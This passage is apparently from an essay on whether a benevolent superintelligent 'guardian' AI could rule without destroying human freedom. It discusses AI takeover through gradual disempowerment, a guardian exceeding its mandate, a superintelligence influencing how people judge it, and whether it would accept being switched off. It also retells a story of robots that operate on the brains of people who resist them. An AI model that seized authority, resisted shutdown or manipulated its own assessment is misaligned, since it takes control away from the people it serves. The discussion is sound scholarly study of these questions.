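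Dahl concludes that no adults are so much better qualified than others that they should have complete and final authority over the government. A superintelligence might well be that much better qualified, so his conclusion does not rule out giving it that authority. The remaining objection is that being right does not give anyone the right to rule. Rost notes that David Estlund calls the opposite assumption the "expert/boss fallacy". Under that assumption, a neighbour who knew more about nutrition than you would have the right to control what you eat.

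Shaveko (2024), in *The democracy and substantive justice*, criticises Dahl's arguments and questions the moral case for universal suffrage, because governing takes virtues and skills that some people have more of than others. A superintelligence would make this argument much stronger. But people do not normally lose their rights because someone else is more skilled. A court that considers appointing a guardian for an old man asks whether he can manage his own affairs. If it asked instead whether someone else would manage them better, almost everyone would need a guardian, even without AI.

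Estlund argues that theories based on a claim not to be ruled by others must also account for who knows better, and he compares the problem to paternalism. Someone who pulls a stranger back from an unsafe bridge hardly wrongs him if the stranger did not know about the danger. If the stranger knew and wanted to cross anyway, the case is much less clear. By the same distinction, a guardian that stops hidden plagues is easier to justify than one that bans mountaineering.

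### Decisions that nobody can follow

The philosopher John Danaher argues in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016) that even good decisions made by algorithms could lose their legitimacy if people could not understand them. He thinks the legitimacy of a public decision depends partly on whether people can take part in the process and understand it. As governments rely more on algorithms too complex for people to follow, citizens become less able to do either. Danaher considers resisting the algorithms and finding ways to live with them, but doubts that either would work without sacrificing other things people value.

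Rost separates two reasons why people might not understand a decision: its basis may be secret, or it may be beyond human understanding. COMPAS, a program that estimates whether an offender will commit another crime, is an example of the first. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges use it as long as they received warnings about its limits. Its developer kept the details secret, but an expert who saw them could have understood them. A superintelligence might make decisions that no human could follow even with full access to its reasoning. Better tools for looking inside AI systems could solve the first problem but not the second.

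People do not always need to understand an authority to have good reason to obey it. For example, a patient can judge a surgeon by her patients' recovery rate. The legal philosopher Joseph Raz argued that an authority is legitimate if following it helps people do what they already have reason to do. Rost thinks this is the most promising defence of rule by AI, but warns that a superintelligence could influence the measures people use to judge it.

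A guardian's record of preventing catastrophes would also be hard to judge. If it arrested a biologist and no plague followed, people could not tell whether it had prevented one or arrested an innocent woman. They could check its evidence if it had found a deadly virus in her freezer, but if it had acted on a prediction from millions of small clues, they would have to trust it. A guardian that intervened only when it could show people evidence they understood would be more legitimate, though it would miss some of the disasters that made a guardian attractive.

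### Dependence and loss of purpose

Jack Williamson's story "With Folded Hands" (1947) describes protection without freedom. Humanoid robots arrive from another planet and offer to do everything for free. Their purpose is to serve and obey people and guard them from harm. They soon take over people's jobs, watch everyone, and forbid anything that might be dangerous. The humanoids operate on the brains of people who resist or cannot be happy.

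Underhill's lodger, Sledge, turns out to have invented the humanoids. After a war that his own discovery had made possible, he designed them so that nobody could misuse them. The two men try to destroy the humanoids' central computer and fail. The humanoids operate on Sledge, who wakes up cheerful and remembers nothing of what he did. At the end Underhill sits with his hands folded, because there is nothing left for him to do.

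A defender of guardian AI could fairly object that the humanoids are badly designed, because their makers gave them a goal that values safety above almost everything else. A truly benevolent guardian would let Underhill climb a ladder. But he would be climbing it only because the guardian allowed it, and he might still have nothing useful to do.

Some activities would still be worthwhile for people who had lost a useful role. A computer beat the world chess champion in 1997, and millions of people still enjoy the game. Friendship and gardening might matter just as much as before. The loss would be greater for people whose work matters to them because others need it, such as a doctor searching for a cure that the guardian could find within hours. Some of them would find other purposes, as many people do when they retire, but retired people can remember having been needed, and people who grew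 up under a guardian might not have that memory.

Dependence could also make the loss of control permanent. If a guardian ran the power stations and farms for a century, nobody alive would have run them. People might keep the legal right to dismiss it, but doing so could cause blackouts and hunger. A guardian that cared about their freedom could have them practise running these systems, much as airlines make pilots practise flying by hand, though people would have to put up with worse service.

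People could lose control through a series of steps that each seem sensible, without any person or AI plotting to seize it. *Gradual Disempowerment* (2025), by Jan Kulveit and colleagues, argues that economies, cultures and governments have served people partly because they depended on human participation. Companies need workers and customers, and governments need taxpayers, officials and soldiers. If AI can fill these roles more cheaply, firms and states that rely on it will outcompete those that don't, and will have less reason to do what people want.

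A guardian with a narrow mandate could similarly become a benevolent dictator, even though people never voted for one. Rost expects legislatures to give such a system more and more tasks because it does them better, each time by a proper vote. A pandemic or a financial crisis could also push it to exceed its mandate, and a grateful public might approve afterwards. And because many problems are connected, a guardian responsible for preventing wars could claim that it needed to manage trade.

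This process is not inevitable. People can decline a more efficient service because they value running things themselves, as towns do when they keep their own councils. But each refusal would have a visible drawback, such as a worse hospital, while the loss of control would be spread over decades.

### Don't people already live under protections they don't manage?

Supporters of a guardian could reply that most people already control very little, and many live well. Few passengers understand air traffic control, and few shoppers could test their food for poison. One vote among a hundred million almost never decides an election. If people can be free while relying on systems they don't understand or control, they could perhaps be free while relying on a guardian.

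The reply works against the view that freedom requires people to understand or manage everything that protects them. It is weaker against Pettit, who asks that citizens share control equally, even if each has little of it alone. For example, voters can dismiss a government together even though none of them could do it individually.

Central banks are a good test, because they are powerful, hard to understand and deliberately independent of politicians. They publish minutes of their meetings, answer legislators' questions and get new leaders from time to time. Rost points out that these checks work separately, so legislators who cannot follow a bank's reasoning can still see that inflation is too high and appoint somebody else or change the bank's mandate. He argues that all the checks would weaken together with a superintelligence, because each depends on people being able to judge the superintelligence's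 performance for themselves.

People can live freely under protections they do not manage if they can change those protections. A guardian they could not remove would be different, even if daily life under it felt the same.

### Could people keep the final say?

The simplest way to make a guardian compatible with freedom would be to ask people first. Adults often limit their own freedom for good reasons, as when a man gives his car keys to a friend before drinking. But he limits only his own freedom, and he gets the keys back in the morning. A worldwide guardian would also rule people who voted against it, and their grandchildren. For most of an AI Nanny's full 200-year term, nobody who had agreed to it would be alive. Consent would make the start of its rule fairer, but it would not let people overrule the guardian later.

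A right to revoke the guardian's power would do more to protect people's freedom, if they could use it. Rost considers several reasons why a superintelligence might accept being switched off. It might want to, or it might conclude that keeping people's trust helps it govern well. In both cases people could overrule it only while it remained willing, and Pettit would still call that domination. Engineers might instead make resistance impossible, but nobody has shown how to do this with a superintelligence. Controlling a more intelligent being need not be a contradiction, since guards can hold a prisoner cleverer than they are, but a guardian would start with far more power than a prisoner.

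A working off switch would also be dangerous. Sledge made his humanoids impossible to tamper with because he feared what people would do with them, and a dictator might want to switch off a guardian that stood in his way. Designers could require a two-thirds vote of the world's countries to switch it off, or a year's delay before the decision took effect. Making the guardian harder to revoke could help it protect people from a reckless faction, but would give them less control over it. Ancient Rome limited its dictators to six months. This worked for Cincinnatus, who resigned once he had dealt with an emergency in 458 BC, but Rost attributes such successes partly to social pressures that might not affect a superintelligence.

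With several guardians, people might have help restraining any one of them. If there were three, and any two could stop the third, one guardian that turned against people would not be enough to defeat them. Rost thinks AIs with different goals could reduce domination and would keep everything from depending on one system. People would then be somewhat like a small country that can keep some independence by playing great powers off against one another. But such a country has little say when the great powers agree, and people could not overrule three guardians acting together. The guardians might also fight, with people caught in between.

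Another idea is to give each citizen a personal AI delegate to explain proposals, bargain on the citizen's behalf and challenge official decisions. *Building Political Superintelligence* expresses the hope that AI could give everyone "access to a sort of political superintelligence" and so make governments smarter. A delegate is closer than a guardian to what people told the Global Dialogues they wanted, an AI that helped them decide. A citizen could dismiss a delegate she disliked, so it would not dominate her the way a guardian would.

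Whether delegates could help people overrule a guardian depends on how capable the delegates were. If they were much weaker than the guardian, they might catch simple mistakes but miss subtle ones. Delegates as capable as the guardian would be just as hard for citizens to check. And finding a bad decision would not give people the power to reverse it. Delegates would therefore do most for freedom if there were no guardian and people used them to make human governments work better.

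### Would a permanent guardian itself be a catastrophe?

The AI Impacts question groups "permanent and severe disempowerment" with extinction. Disempowerment by a permanent guardian would be permanent by definition, but it is less clear whether it would be as severe as extinction. Someone who agrees with Sparrow might say it would be, though a person can object strongly to being a pet and still prefer it to being dead. Rule by Tegmark's gatekeeper, which has only one task, would be much harder to count as severe than rule by a guardian that ran everything.

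Because of this uncertainty, researchers who expect the same future could give different answers to the survey. Two researchers might both see a 4% chance of extinction, a 4% chance of a cruel AI ruler and a 12% chance of a permanent benevolent one. If one counts the benevolent ruler as severe disempowerment and the other does not, the first will answer 20% and the second 8%. AI Impacts could find out how often this happens by asking separately about extinction, hostile rule and benevolent rule.

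It also affects the case for a guardian. The calculation of a guardian's required safety assumed that life under a working guardian is not a catastrophe. If it is, building a permanent guardian to prevent catastrophe would cause one even if the guardian worked. Supporters who cite the survey's 10% as the danger to avoid must therefore explain why a guardian would not be part of that danger.

Most people would probably consider living permanently under a working guardian a loss, but a smaller one than extinction. Let *d* be the size of that loss, on a scale from 0 (no loss) to 1 (as bad as extinction). A perfect guardian would replace a risk *h* of extinction with a guaranteed loss of *d*, so on this measure it is worth having only if *d* is less than *h*. Someone who puts the risk at 10% should accept such a guardian only if she considers the permanent loss of self-government less than a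 tenth as bad as extinction.

An imperfect guardian has to meet a stricter standard. Suppose it removes 80% of the original risk but has a 5% chance of causing a catastrophe itself. Someone who puts the original risk at 10% could reasonably accept it only if *d* is below about 0.03, and someone who puts the risk at 25% only if *d* is below about 0.17. These limits assume that people would otherwise keep control of their future. If they were going to lose it gradually anyway, a guardian would take less from them, and they could reasonably accept a higher *d*.
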